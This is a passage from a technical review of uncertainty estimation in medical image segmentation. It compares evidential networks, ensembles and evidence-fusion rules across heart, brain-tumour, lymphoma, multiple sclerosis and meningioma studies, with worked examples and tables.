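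*Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops the same group's idea further in a method called PriUS. They measured the rank correlation of uncertainty with image contrast, the amount of added noise, and distance from the nearest boundary. By their principles, uncertainty should fall as contrast or distance from the boundary increases, and rise with noise.

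| | Contrast (should be negative) | Noise (should be positive) | Distance (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heart MRI** | | | |
| PriUS | −0.597 | 0.973 | −0.767 |
| DEviS | 0.104 | −0.020 | −0.320 |
| Ensemble | 0.077 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| **Skin photographs** | | | |
| PriUS | −0.478 | 0.832 | −0.492 |
| DEviS | −0.015 | 0.044 | −0.567 |
| Ensemble | 0.033 | 0.077 | −0.383 |
| **Heart CT** | | | |
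| PriUS | −0.501 | 0.966 | −0.414 |
| DEviS | 0.184 | 0.394 | −0.655 |
| Ensemble | −0.051 | 0.091 | −0.472 |

On heart MRI, the vacuity of DEviS did not rise with noise, and on both heart datasets it was slightly higher at sharp boundaries than at blurred ones. Zou and colleagues had described DEviS as assigning higher uncertainty to noisy and masked pixels. The two groups used different images, and a competitor may not have retrained DEviS as well as its developers would have, but the behaviour Zou and colleagues saw in example images does not seem dependable.

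The high figures for PriUS are less surprising because its training objective rewards the same relationships that the correlations measure. In open peer review of the 2025 paper, two of the three reviewers called its metrics "reverse-engineered", and one of them recommended rejection. The authors replied that the metrics test how well a network has learned the principles. They also argued that human-like uncertainty should come from the image's content, not from access to the correct labels.

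In that reply, Li and colleagues concede that the map may become worse at marking errors, and their own experiments suggest that it does. On the retinal photographs, the map's overlap with errors was 0.337 for the network without any of the new training and 0.275 for the full method, while calibration error hardly changed (0.022 against 0.024). Li and colleagues accept that the overlap "can be traded off". The 2026 paper does not report overlap with errors or calibration, so we cannot tell whether the stronger version of the method marks errors even less well.

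PriUS is also sensitive to its training settings. On heart MRI it reached a Dice score of 91.1%, the same as with all three of its uncertainty penalties removed. Removing only the distance penalty lowered the score to 54.7%, and doubling the width of the boundary zone from 8 to 16 pixels lowered it to 25.8%. Sui and colleagues chose the penalty weights separately for each dataset, and one weight differs by a factor of 100 between the two heart datasets.

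There is still a case for this kind of map, because a radiologist can understand why uncertainty is high along a faint boundary, whereas an unexplained bright patch may be easy to dismiss. But the radiologist can already see that the boundary is faint, and anyone can compute the distance to a predicted outline without an uncertainty estimate. The radiologist cannot tell from the scan alone where the network has misread a clear image.

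### Matching expert disagreement

Experts often outline the same scan differently, as the two oncologists did in the prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues. A voxel counted as an error near an edge may therefore be one that another expert would have labelled as the network did. An uncertainty map that matches errors measured against one expert's outline partly reflects that expert's habits.

When each training image has several expert outlines, a network can be trained to predict how much the experts disagree. If three of five experts include a pixel in the tumour, the variance of their labels is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and if all five agree it is zero. Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *LEXU*, trained a single-pass network that focuses on the regions where experts disagree. Its uncertainty correlated with expert disagreement 55% better than leading alternatives over whole images and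 23% better pixel by pixel, and its segmentation was competitive. These are relative gains, so the 55% could mean a rise in correlation from 0.20 to 0.31 or from 0.50 to 0.78.

Researchers can observe disagreement between experts, unlike a network's ignorance, but this requires several experts to outline every training image, which few datasets offer. Disagreement also misses the errors that matter most for an automatic system, those that no expert would make. If every expert agrees about ordinary scans with a pacemaker, but the network was never trained on such scans, a map trained on disagreement would not be expected to show uncertainty there. Some studies test the same idea with less expert labelling. For example, *Segmenting with Confidence*, a study of meningiomas (tumours of the membranes around the brain), looked at regions a neuroradiologist had rated as difficult.

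### What drives uncertainty about multiple sclerosis lesions

In *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors*, Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025) examined what uncertainty responds to, without modifying it. They used an ensemble of five nnU-Nets, so their results concern ensembles and not evidential networks. The task was to find lesions in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where damage from multiple sclerosis may cover only a few voxels. They trained on patients from Basel and tested on other Basel patients and on 43 patients from Lausanne, whose scans came from a different machine and were labelled by different experts.

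They gave each predicted lesion a single uncertainty score:

$$\text{LSU}=1-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\text{IoU}(L,L^k)$$

$L$ is the lesion in the ensemble's combined prediction, $L^k$ is the same lesion in network $k$'s prediction, and IoU, the intersection over union, is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the five IoU values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, the average is 0.62 and the uncertainty is 0.38.

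On the Basel test patients, the rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.545. In Lausanne it was 0.353, and the average Dice score fell from 0.62 to 0.32. Uncertainty therefore tracked error less closely at the hospital where the network made more mistakes, which is where a clinician would need it most. The uncertainty score also exists only for lesions that the network predicted. In Lausanne the network found an average of 38% of each patient's lesions, so the rest had no score.

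Molchanova and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict each lesion's uncertainty from 156 features, including its segmentation quality, size, shape, brightness and position. In the Basel test patients, segmentation quality alone explained 23% of the variation in uncertainty, and all the features together explained 47%. In the Lausanne patients, quality alone explained none of the variation and the full set explained 31%. The strongest predictor was the ratio of a lesion's surface to its volume, which is high for small or elongated lesions. Overlap with cortical grey matter also mattered, while the patient's age, sex and disability had little influence.

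They asked five specialists who label such lesions what makes the work difficult. Four of the five named small lesions, lesions just beneath the surface of the brain, low contrast and low scan resolution. The ensemble was therefore uncertain about roughly the same lesions that people find hard. Part of this agreement may come from how the score is calculated. If one network misses two voxels of an eight-voxel lesion, the intersection over union is 0.75, but if it misses two voxels of an 800-voxel lesion, it is above 0.99. Small lesions will score as more uncertain than large ones even when the networks differ by the same few voxels, so a threshold on this score would mostly flag small lesions for a clinician.

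An equivalent study of evidential networks would fit vacuity and dissonance to the same features at two hospitals, to test whether vacuity tracks unfamiliar lesions better than small ones. The published DEviS and PriUS experiments do not include such a study.

### Uncertainty as a training signal

Much of the evidential work on segmentation uses uncertainty to improve semi-supervised learning, in which a network trains on a few scans with expert outlines and many without. The network's own predictions on the unlabelled scans serve as provisional labels, some of them wrong, and an uncertainty estimate can determine how much each voxel counts. *EVIL (2023)* was an early evidential method of this kind. *Co-Evidential Fusion with Information Volume for Medical Image Segmentation* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) has two networks label unlabelled scans for each other, and combines the evidence from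 labelled and mixed images to suppress unreliable labels. Such studies typically report that segmentation improves when labels are scarce, but this does not test whether uncertainty tracks error. Giving less weight to every voxel near a boundary might improve training whether or not the network was wrong there. Conversely, in Tan and colleagues' active learning test, uncertainty marked errors fairly well but did not help training.

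The evidence formula in *EVIL*, $\exp(K\tanh z)$, also limits the range of its vacuity. With two classes, the evidence for each class always lies between 0.14 and 7.4, so a pixel with the most evidence possible for one class and the least for the other still has a vacuity of 0.21, however clear the image. DEviS sets no upper limit on evidence, and the same vacuity there would correspond to a total of only about 7.5 units. A reader therefore could not compare the two maps by their colours.

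Yang and colleagues feed the uncertainty map back into the network while it segments. The first round starts from a map of complete uncertainty. Each later round uses the previous map to direct the network's attention to uncertain regions, and the process stops when the map barely changes. They argue that the usual penalty on misleading evidence does harm at blurred edges, because it suppresses evidence for a second plausible class. They add a loss term meant to let the network lower its loss at such pixels by raising its vacuity. As printed, $(1-p)\log u$, with $p$ the probability of the correct class, the term does the opposite and rewards confident mistakes, so a minus sign is presumably missing. They also measured uncertainty–error overlap, which tests the map itself in a way that a gain in Dice score does not. Each extra round reduces the speed advantage that made a single evidential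 pass attractive.

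## Combining evidence from several kinds of scan

Doctors often image one tumour in several ways because each kind of scan shows something the others miss. For lymphoma, a cancer of the lymphatic system, they usually use PET and CT. PET highlights tissue with a high metabolic rate, such as active tumours, and CT shows the anatomy in finer detail. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2022) note in *Lymphoma segmentation from 3D PET-CT images using a deep evidential network* that PET images are blurred and that the brain and bladder also look bright on them. PET evidence may therefore suggest a tumour at the bladder when CT evidence suggests healthy tissue.

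Brain tumour patients are usually scanned with four MRI sequences, which are different settings of the same scanner. Zhou, Li and colleagues explain in *A reliable framework for brain tumor segmentation via multi-modal fusion* that FLAIR and T2 show oedema well, while T1 and T1Gd (T1 after an injection of contrast agent) show the core of the tumour. A voxel of oedema can look abnormal on FLAIR and normal on T1Gd when neither scan is faulty, so disagreement between scans does not always indicate error.

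Many segmentation networks stack all the scans into one input and learn how to combine them. Evidential methods instead run a separate network on each scan and merge the outputs with an explicit rule, so anyone can check by hand how the rule handles conflicts between them.

### Dempster's rule

Suppose the network for scan A gives class $k$ a belief of $b^A_k$ and leaves an uncertainty of $u^A$, and the network for scan B does the same with $b^B_k$ and $u^B$. Dempster's rule, which comes from the belief theory behind evidential learning, combines them as

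$$b_k=\frac{b^A_k b^B_k+b^A_k u^B+u^A b^B_k}{1-\kappa},\qquad u=\frac{u^A u^B}{1-\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\sum_{j\neq k} b^A_j\, b^B_k$$

The rule multiplies every mass from A by every mass from B. Products of masses on two different classes represent contradictory evidence, and their sum is the conflict $\kappa$. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest to sum to 1.

If both networks give tumour a belief of 0.8 and leave 0.2 uncertain, there is no conflict. The combined belief in tumour is 0.96 and the uncertainty falls to 0.04, which is reasonable if the two scans are independent sources. If scan A instead gives 0.8 to tumour and scan B gives 0.8 to healthy tissue, again with 0.2 uncertain in each, the conflict is 0.64, which leaves 0.36 of the mass. Each class then gets 0.16/0.36, or 0.44, and the uncertainty is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. The combined uncertainty is about half of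 what either scan gave alone, even though the scans disagree.

This happens with any two opinions, because the conflict cannot exceed $(1-u^A)(1-u^B)$, so the combined uncertainty is never higher than the lower of the two inputs. In Dirichlet terms, each scan in the example has 8 units of evidence for its class, and the combined opinion has 8 for tumour and 8 for healthy tissue. The disagreement still shows in the dissonance of 0.89, but a map coloured by vacuity would make this voxel look safer than one with a single scan.

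*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* gives a more extreme case, due to Lotfi Zadeh. One source assigns 0.99 to class 1 and 0.01 to class 3, and the other assigns 0.99 to class 2 and 0.01 to class 3. Dempster's rule then assigns all the belief to class 3, although both sources gave it only 0.01. This result depends on neither source leaving any mass uncertain. If each source moves just 0.01 from its most likely class to uncertainty, classes 1 and 2 get 0.49 each and class 3 gets 0.015. Evidential networks always leave a little uncertainty, so they should avoid Zadeh's result, but the combined uncertainty in this example is still only 0.005.

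Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources. PET and CT networks learn from the same patients and expert outlines, so they may share mistakes, and the rule would count a shared mistake as two separate pieces of evidence.

### Weakening an unreliable scan

One remedy is to weaken a scan's evidence before combining it, an operation known as discounting. Given a reliability $\beta$ between 0 and 1, it multiplies every belief by $\beta$ and adds what is left over to the uncertainty:

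$$b'_k=\beta\, b_k,\qquad u'=1-\beta+\beta u$$

If scan A in the conflicting example has a reliability of 0.5, its belief in tumour drops to 0.4 and its uncertainty rises to 0.6. Dempster's rule then gives 0.12 to tumour, 0.71 to healthy tissue and 0.18 to uncertainty, so the combined result mostly follows scan B.

The hard part is choosing the reliability. Discounted Belief Fusion calculates it for each case from how strongly the sources conflict. With two sources, the conflict is half the sum of the absolute differences between their expected probabilities, multiplied by $(1-u^A)(1-u^B)$. In the example this is 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51, so both scans get a reliability of 0.49. The method then averages the evidence instead of using Dempster's rule. The table compares the combined uncertainty under four rules when each scan starts with an uncertainty of 0.2.

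| Rule | Scans agree | Scans conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Adding the evidence | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Averaging the evidence | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Discounting by conflict, then averaging | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Only the last rule raises the uncertainty above that of a single scan when scans conflict, though it does not lower the uncertainty when they agree. In tests on five non-medical datasets, the researchers created conflict by replacing one input with an input from another class, then checked whether uncertainty identified the altered cases. The rule's area under the ROC curve was 1.00 on one dataset and 0.80 on another, compared with 0.72 and 0.61 for Dempster's rule. On a dataset where every input was already very uncertain, both rules were close to chance (0.53 and 0.54).

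Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning*, instead learn the reliabilities from training data, with one for each combination of scan type and class. They apply them to the plausibility of a class, which is its belief plus the uncertainty, or the share of the mass that does not contradict it:

$$pl'_k = 1-\beta_k+\beta_k\, pl_k$$

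The network multiplies these values across the scans and rescales the products into probabilities. A scan cannot lower the plausibility of class $k$ below $1-\beta_k$, so a low reliability limits how far that scan can rule the class out.

The reliabilities that Denœux presented in July 2026 for brain tumours show the effect of discounting. FLAIR has a reliability of 0.879 for oedema but only 0.264 for enhancing tumour, the part that brightens with contrast agent. T1Gd has 0.959 and 0.996, respectively. In a hypothetical voxel, FLAIR gives plausibilities of 0.9 for oedema and 0.1 for enhancing tumour, and T1Gd gives 0.2 and 0.9. Without discounting, the products are 0.18 for oedema and 0.09 for enhancing tumour, so the voxel is labelled oedema. With discounting, they are 0.21 and 0.69, so it is labelled enhancing tumour, because FLAIR's low plausibility for that class now has little effect.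 Zhou and colleagues assign similar roles by hand, deciding in advance that FLAIR and T1Gd should guide the processing of T1 and T2.

### Belief functions from prototypes

Huang and colleagues do not use the Dirichlet output layer. Each scan type has its own feature extractor, such as a U-Net, which reduces every voxel to a few numbers (two for lymphoma and four for brain tumours). A layer of prototypes, the typical points in feature space that Denœux proposed in 2000, then turns these numbers into beliefs. For prototype $i$ at distance $d_i$ from the voxel,

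$$s_i=a_i\, e^{-\gamma_i d_i^2},\qquad m_i(k)=v_{ik}\,s_i,\qquad m_i(\text{all classes})=1-s_i$$

where $v_{ik}$ is the prototype's membership in class $k$, and $a_i$ and $\gamma_i$ are learned constants. Dempster's rule combines the prototypes, 10 for lymphoma and 20 for brain tumours, into one opinion per scan.

Huang and colleagues' system derives ignorance from distance. They train it with Dice losses alone, one on each scan's segmentation and one on the combined result, and do not penalize misleading evidence. They describe the Dirichlet method as a Bayesian approach to class probabilities, even though its output has the same form as their system's.

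Increasing ignorance with distance from the prototypes is attractive, but it has limits. Dempster's rule treats the prototypes as independent, so a voxel moderately far from ten prototypes of the same class, each contributing a mass of 0.3 to that class, would have an ignorance of only $0.7^{10}$, or about 0.03. A voxel close to both a tumour prototype and a healthy one would produce the conflict from the earlier example within a single scan. The distance is also measured between learned features, so the feature extractor could map unfamiliar tissue close to a prototype.

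### Results on lymphoma and brain tumours

The figures in Denœux's 2026 summary come from the 2023 fusion study, which appeared in a journal in 2025, and from the 2022 lymphoma paper. For lymphoma, Huang and colleagues split PET-CT scans of 173 patients into 138 for training, 17 for validation and 18 for testing, and repeated the experiment five times. They measured calibration only over the foreground, which leaves out much of the easy background.

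| Lymphoma | Calibration error | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PET and CT** | | | | |
| U-Net | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.310 | 0.770 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.400 | 0.801 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.343 | 0.802 |
| Prototype layer, stacked scans | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.191 | 0.805 |
| Prototype layers, evidential fusion | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.180 | 0.811 |
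| **One scan only** | | | | |
| Prototype layer, PET | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.195 | 0.781 |
| Prototype layer, CT | 0.131 | 0.156 | 0.521 | 0.543 |
| U-Net, CT | 0.133 | 0.157 | 0.571 | 0.544 |

The fusion network had the best average on every measure, but most of the gain in log-likelihood came from the prototype layer (0.310 to 0.191) and little from the fusion (0.191 to 0.180). The Dice difference of 0.006 between the two prototype networks was not statistically significant. The 2022 paper reported a Dice score of 0.846 for the stacked prototype network on the same 173 patients, against 0.805 here, so the setup evidently affects Dice more than the choice between these two networks does.

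The learned reliabilities for PET were above 0.99 for both classes. CT had 0.863 for background and 0.975 for lymphoma, so it could count heavily against lymphoma but less heavily against background. This makes sense if CT is better at showing that a bright PET spot is a normal organ than at finding tumours. The reliabilities are the values that improved Dice scores during training, so they should not be read as estimates of accuracy. CT alone gives a Dice score of only 0.54, despite its reliability of 0.975 for lymphoma.

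For brain tumours, the study used 1,251 patients from BraTS2021, a public challenge dataset, and again split them five times, each time into 834 for training, 208 for validation and 209 for testing. It tested three feature extractors, including nnFormer, a transformer. The table shows the Dice score averaged over three overlapping tumour regions and the calibration error within a box around the tumour.

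| Brain tumours | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Prototype layer | Evidential fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| U-Net | 0.071 | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.060 |
| nnU-Net | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| nnFormer | 0.055 | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| **Dice** | | | | |
| U-Net | 0.837 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.864 |
| nnU-Net | 0.851 | 0.859 | 0.863 | 0.875 |
| nnFormer | 0.877 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.893 |

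Fusion improved the Dice score with all three extractors. With nnFormer, the score rose most for the dead and non-enhancing core, from 0.740 to 0.805. This region is hard to see on any single sequence. Fusion clearly improved calibration for the U-Net, but the gain nearly disappeared with the stronger extractors, and with nnU-Net fusion only matched dropout. Huang and colleagues did not run an ensemble on this dataset because they lacked the computing resources, and they did not try temperature scaling on either dataset. In the ultrasound audit by Song and colleagues, temperature scaling was enough to remove the evidential network's advantage in calibration.

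None of these measures shows whether the wrong voxels are the uncertain ones, and the fusion network's method of combining evidence makes that harder to test. To keep the computation simple, the network combines only plausibilities, so its final output is a probability for each class with no ignorance mass. Two scans in complete conflict and two scans with no evidence both give tumour a probability of 0.5. A clinician could tell these cases apart only by looking at the separate opinions for each scan.

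The group's earlier work was simpler. Huang, Denœux and colleagues (2021), in *Deep PET/CT fusion with Dempster-Shafer theory for lymphoma segmentation*, merged the outputs of separate PET and CT networks and reached a Dice score of 0.726. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2021) added maps of ignorance in *Evidential segmentation of 3D PET/CT images*. *Evidence fusion with contextual discounting for multi-modality medical image segmentation* (2022) added reliabilities for each class but covered only brain tumours.

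### When a scan is poor or missing

The 2023 study did not remove or deliberately degrade any scans at test time. Huang and colleagues mention that their design can work with some scans missing, but do not consider this crucial for segmentation because all the scans are usually available. *LASSNet* (2026) lists reasons why MRI sequences do go missing, including cost, protocol differences, artefacts and patient movement. Moayedikia's *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) notes that nobody had evaluated the Huang network with whole scans missing.

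In theory, a missing scan is easy to handle by setting its belief to zero for every class and its uncertainty to 1, so that Dempster's rule returns the other scan's opinion unchanged. The effect on confidence depends on what the missing scan would have shown. With the plausibility formula and full reliability, one scan that gives tumour a belief of 0.8 produces a tumour probability of 0.83. An equally strong second scan would raise this to 0.96 if it agreed, so losing it lowers confidence, as it should. If it disagreed, it would lower the probability to 0.5, so losing it makes the system more confident.

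A poor scan is harder to handle than a missing one, because the learned reliabilities are the same for every patient. A PET scan blurred by movement gets the same reliability, above 0.99, as a sharp one. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* criticises the approach for using fixed reliabilities. Any extra uncertainty about the blurred scan would have to come from the prototype layer, and the lymphoma results give little reason to rely on it. On CT alone, where the network made by far the most errors, the calibration error was 0.131 with prototypes and 0.133 without them.

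The size of the problem depends on which scan is missing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested all 15 combinations of the four MRI sequences in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*. Their model generates several possible outlines from random noise and uses the disagreement between them as the uncertainty, so it is not evidential. For the whole tumour, the Dice score was 0.955 with all four sequences, 0.904 with FLAIR alone, 0.766 with the other three and 0.281 with contrast-enhanced T1 alone. All these scores are optimistic because the scans were cropped around the true tumour. The Huang network gave contrast-enhanced T1 a reliability of 0.959 for oedema, which forms the outer edge of the whole tumour. If FLAIR were missing, the network would still give nearly full weight to a sequence that shows this edge poorly.

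In an example patient from the Nguyen study, the generated outlines differed only along a thin rim when all four sequences were available, but over most of the tumour with contrast-enhanced T1 alone. This is desirable, but Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how well the disagreement matched the errors, or compare it with an ensemble or dropout.

The closest evidential test with missing inputs concerns survival prediction. *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities* (Xing, Mo and colleagues, including Ling Huang, 2026) combines tissue slides with gene activity and treats a missing input as zero evidence. For breast cancer patients with both inputs, the model ranked 71.5% of patient pairs in the right order of survival after training with a 60% missing rate, compared with 74.0% after training on complete data. The error of its predicted survival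 probabilities barely changed (a time-averaged Brier score of 0.059 against 0.057). This is encouraging, but the model makes one prediction per patient, so the result provides little evidence about the edge of an outline.

*EnTrust*, by Mahapatra, Das and colleagues (2026), treats conflict between scans as the main source of uncertainty and compares its method with DEviS and a five-network ensemble on four datasets with several scans per patient. DEviS, the Dirichlet method of Zou and colleagues, was worse than the ensemble on all four datasets, both in calibration and in giving wrong voxels higher uncertainty. On brain tumours, DEviS had a calibration error of 0.152, against 0.121 for the ensemble, and an area under the ROC curve for finding errors of 0.785, against 0.812. Tan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking on heart and prostate scans. Mahapatra and colleagues were promoting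 their own method, which beat both, so they had no obvious reason to favour the ensemble over DEviS. They did not include the Huang network.

Mahapatra and colleagues argue that a radiologist who sees a conflict between FLAIR and contrast-enhanced T1 at a tumour's edge can order another sequence, whereas one who sees only a general warning of low confidence would not know what to do next. But the two sequences should differ wherever there is oedema, so some of the highlighted conflict will be a normal feature of the disease. Mahapatra and colleagues acknowledge that only studies with human readers can show whether the map is useful beyond marking edges that clinicians already expect to be uncertain.

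## From voxel uncertainty to an interval for tumour volume

Doctors often act on a tumour's size rather than the exact position of its edge. Meningiomas, for example, usually grow slowly, and many patients never need treatment. In *Growth dynamics of untreated meningiomas*, Strand, Wågø and colleagues (2023) followed 235 patients for a median of five years, with at least three MRI scans each. Counting a 15% change in volume as real, they found that 59% of the tumours grew, 27% stayed stable and 14% shrank. Only 13 patients had surgery. If software measures 10.0 mL on one scan and 11.5 mL on the next, a neurosurgeon needs to know whether the tumour grew or the network drew its edge slightly differently. A map of doubtful voxels cannot answer this because it does not give the error in millilitres.

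*Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026) turns evidential uncertainty into an interval around the tumour volume. The team, based mainly at the University of California San Francisco, wanted intervals that contain the true volume in 95% of scans. The actual share of scans where this happens is called the interval coverage.

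### Five networks and three masks

The method uses an ensemble of five evidential networks because other researchers had found that a single one can give unreliable uncertainty estimates. At every voxel, each network outputs evidence for tumour and evidence for healthy tissue, and these two values define a Beta distribution.

The five Beta distributions at a voxel form a mixture with equal weights. To sample from it, the software picks a network at random, draws a tumour probability from that network's distribution, and repeats this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the draws enclose the middle 95%. The software then builds three masks, which are sets of voxels that count as tumour. With a cut-off of 0.5, they are:

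- a strict mask, with the voxels whose 2.5th percentile is above 0.5
- a central mask, with the voxels whose average probability is above 0.5
- an inclusive mask, with the voxels whose 97.5th percentile is above 0.5

Multiplying each mask's voxel count by the volume of one voxel gives a lower, a middle and an upper tumour volume. The table shows three voxels from an imagined meningioma. At each voxel, each network has 9 units of evidence for one class and none for the other.

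| | Core | Inner edge | Outer edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks for tumour / healthy | 5 / 0 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 |
| Average probability of tumour | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2.5th percentile | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 97.5th percentile | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Masks that include the voxel | all three | central, inclusive | inclusive |

If the scan has 8,000 core voxels and 1,500 of each edge type, and each voxel is 1 mm³, the tumour's volume is 9.5 mL, with an interval from 8.0 to 11.0 mL.

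A single network can remove a voxel from the strict mask. The 2.5th percentile is above 0.5 only if less than 2.5% of the mixture lies below 0.5. Each network supplies a fifth of the mixture, so a network with more than 12.5% of its own distribution below 0.5 is enough to exclude the voxel. By the same arithmetic, a single network can add a voxel to the inclusive mask. The width of the interval therefore depends heavily on the network that differs most from the others. If one of the five confidently misses the whole tumour, the strict mask is empty and the interval starts at zero.

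The study's preprint, *Segmenting with Confidence*, also splits the variance at each voxel into the average variance of the five Beta distributions, labelled "aleatoric-like", and the variance of their means, labelled "epistemic-like". At the inner edge voxel, these two parts are 0.007 and 0.107. Under Tan and colleagues' definitions, the first would also be epistemic.

### Errors that move together

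The interval's upper end is right only if all 3,000 edge voxels in the example are tumour, and its lower end only if none are. The method thus treats all the voxel errors as moving together. In general, the variance of a volume is

$$\mathrm{Var}(V)=\sum_i\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j)$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if voxel $i$ is tumour and 0 if not, and the volume is in voxels. If the edge voxels were independent, only the terms with $i=j$ would remain. The standard deviation would be about 24 voxels and the 95% interval about 0.1 mL wide, against 3.0 mL when they all move together. The truth is somewhere in between. Neighbouring voxels tend to be wrong together, because one misread stretch of border shifts the outline for all of them, but a mistake at the front of a tumour need not come with one at the back.

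Eaton-Rosen, Bragman and colleagues (2018), in *Towards safe deep learning*, had turned voxel percentiles into volumes in this way, using dropout networks and scans of 285 brain tumour patients. They also tried the more obvious approach of running a network 20 times and measuring the volume each time, but the 20 volumes were almost identical and their range was too narrow to serve as an interval. Taking percentiles at each voxel, which they described as equivalent to maximising the correlation between voxels, gave wider intervals. These could still be too narrow, so they rescaled the intervals to fit validation patients. The UCSF preprint describes no such rescaling. *Stochastic Segmentation Networks* (2020) avoids the assumption of maximal correlation by modelling how the uncertainty at different pixels is correlated. A network can then generate whole plausible outlines, and the spread of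 their volumes could serve as the interval.

An interval built on perfect correlation can still be too narrow, partly because the masks reflect doubt about the probability of tumour but not the doubt that remains when that probability is known. Suppose all five networks have evidence of 80 for tumour and 120 for healthy tissue at each voxel of a blurred rim. The average probability is 0.40 and the 97.5th percentile is 0.47, so none of the masks includes these voxels. But if the probability of 0.40 is right, two fifths of them are tumour. With 3,000 such voxels, the upper end of the interval would be 1.2 mL too low.

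Dice training can also shift the central volume. *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias* (2019) contrasts soft Dice with cross-entropy, which gives an unbiased volume estimate if the network's probabilities are right. Suppose a scan has 1,000 voxels that are certainly tumour and 1,000 independent voxels that each have a 0.45 chance of being tumour. The expected volume is 1,450 voxels. Labelling all the doubtful voxels as tumour gives a Dice score of about 0.84 and leaving them out gives 0.82, so a network that maximises Dice would report 2,000 voxels. Guennoun and colleagues trained their networks with a Dice loss that also penalises high variance, plus the usual penalty on misleading evidence. Their central volumes could therefore be biased, and an interval built around a biased volume must be wider to contain the true one.

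### Coverage on 68 scans

Guennoun and colleagues trained their evidential networks on 1,655 contrast-enhanced MRI scans from 788 patients, including scans taken after surgery. They produced most of the training outlines by training an initial network on part of the data, using it to outline the full set, and discarding the clearly wrong results. The evidential networks may therefore have learned some of the initial network's biases, and the discarded scans were probably among the harder ones.

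The test set started with 93 scans from 55 other patients. Removing tumours smaller than 0.3 mL left 68 scans from 43 patients. The preprint says in one place that a neuroradiologist drew the test outlines, and in another that the neuroradiologist corrected existing outlines voxel by voxel, under a senior colleague's supervision. People tend to leave errors in outlines they correct, as Guberina and colleagues found in radiotherapy, so if the starting outlines came from a similar network, the reference volumes could be biased towards the software's.

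The study compared two evidential ensembles. One had five SegResNets, a convolutional design. The other had two SegResNets, two transformer-based SWIN UNETRs and one DiNTS, whose design comes from an automated search. Each network also had a different sample of the training data and a different penalty on misleading evidence. The study compared the intervals mainly with those from Monte Carlo dropout on an ordinary softmax network, at two dropout rates.

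The published abstract describes the volume estimates as well calibrated, and the preprint gives the coverage figures. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages, and the plausible ranges are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to show how much a percentage from a small sample can vary by chance. The correlations are between the interval's relative width and three kinds of error.

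| | Evidential, mixed designs | Evidential, one design | Dropout, rate 0.5 | Dropout, rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (target 95%) | 93% | 87% | 72% | 66% |
| Scans covered, of 68 | 63 | 59 | 49 | 45 |
| Plausible range | 84–97% | 77–93% | 60–81% | 54–76% |
| Correlation with outline error (1 − Dice) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Correlation with surface distance | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
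| Correlation with volume error | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Dropout's intervals were clearly too narrow. The evidence that mixing designs helps is much weaker, because the mixed evidential ensemble covered only four more scans than the other one. Even if it covered every scan that the other did, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.125. The scans are also not independent, because some patients had more than one. If the data were only as informative as 43 independent scans, the plausible range for the mixed ensemble's coverage would be about 81% to 98%.

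Interval width correlated with volume error about as strongly for dropout as for the evidential ensembles, and more strongly than for the mixed ensemble (0.74 against 0.63). Dropout therefore ranked the scans well by error but made nearly all its intervals too short, which a single scaling factor might largely correct.

The preprint reports a median Dice score of 0.93 for an ordinary softmax ensemble of five SegResNets but omits its coverage, which would be an important comparison. Some of the evidential ensemble's advantage over dropout may therefore come from using five networks and not from the evidence they output. The evidential ensemble is also slower than a single evidential network because it needs five passes, though the dropout network needs 20.

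The segmentation was good, with median Dice scores of 0.93 for the mixed ensemble and 0.95 for the single-design one. A standard nnU-Net trained on the same scans reached only 0.77, which is surprisingly low. *Automated deep learning–based segmentation and volumetric analysis of meningiomas* (de Wilde, Zanier and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.92 for an nnU-Net trained on 100 patients and tested on 88 outside cases. Those patients were awaiting surgery and had large tumours (a median of about 24 mL in the outside cases), so the task was probably easier, but the nnU-Net in the UCSF comparison may also have been weaker than it needed to be.

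The outside test on 353 meningioma patients from Duke University gave a median Dice score of 0.92. This is a good sign for the outlines, but it does not test the intervals, because the preprint reports no coverage for these patients. The team also ran the single-design ensemble on them, not the mixed one with 93% coverage. In Molchanova and colleagues' study of multiple sclerosis, an ensemble's uncertainty tracked error less well at a second hospital, so the UCSF coverage might not hold elsewhere.

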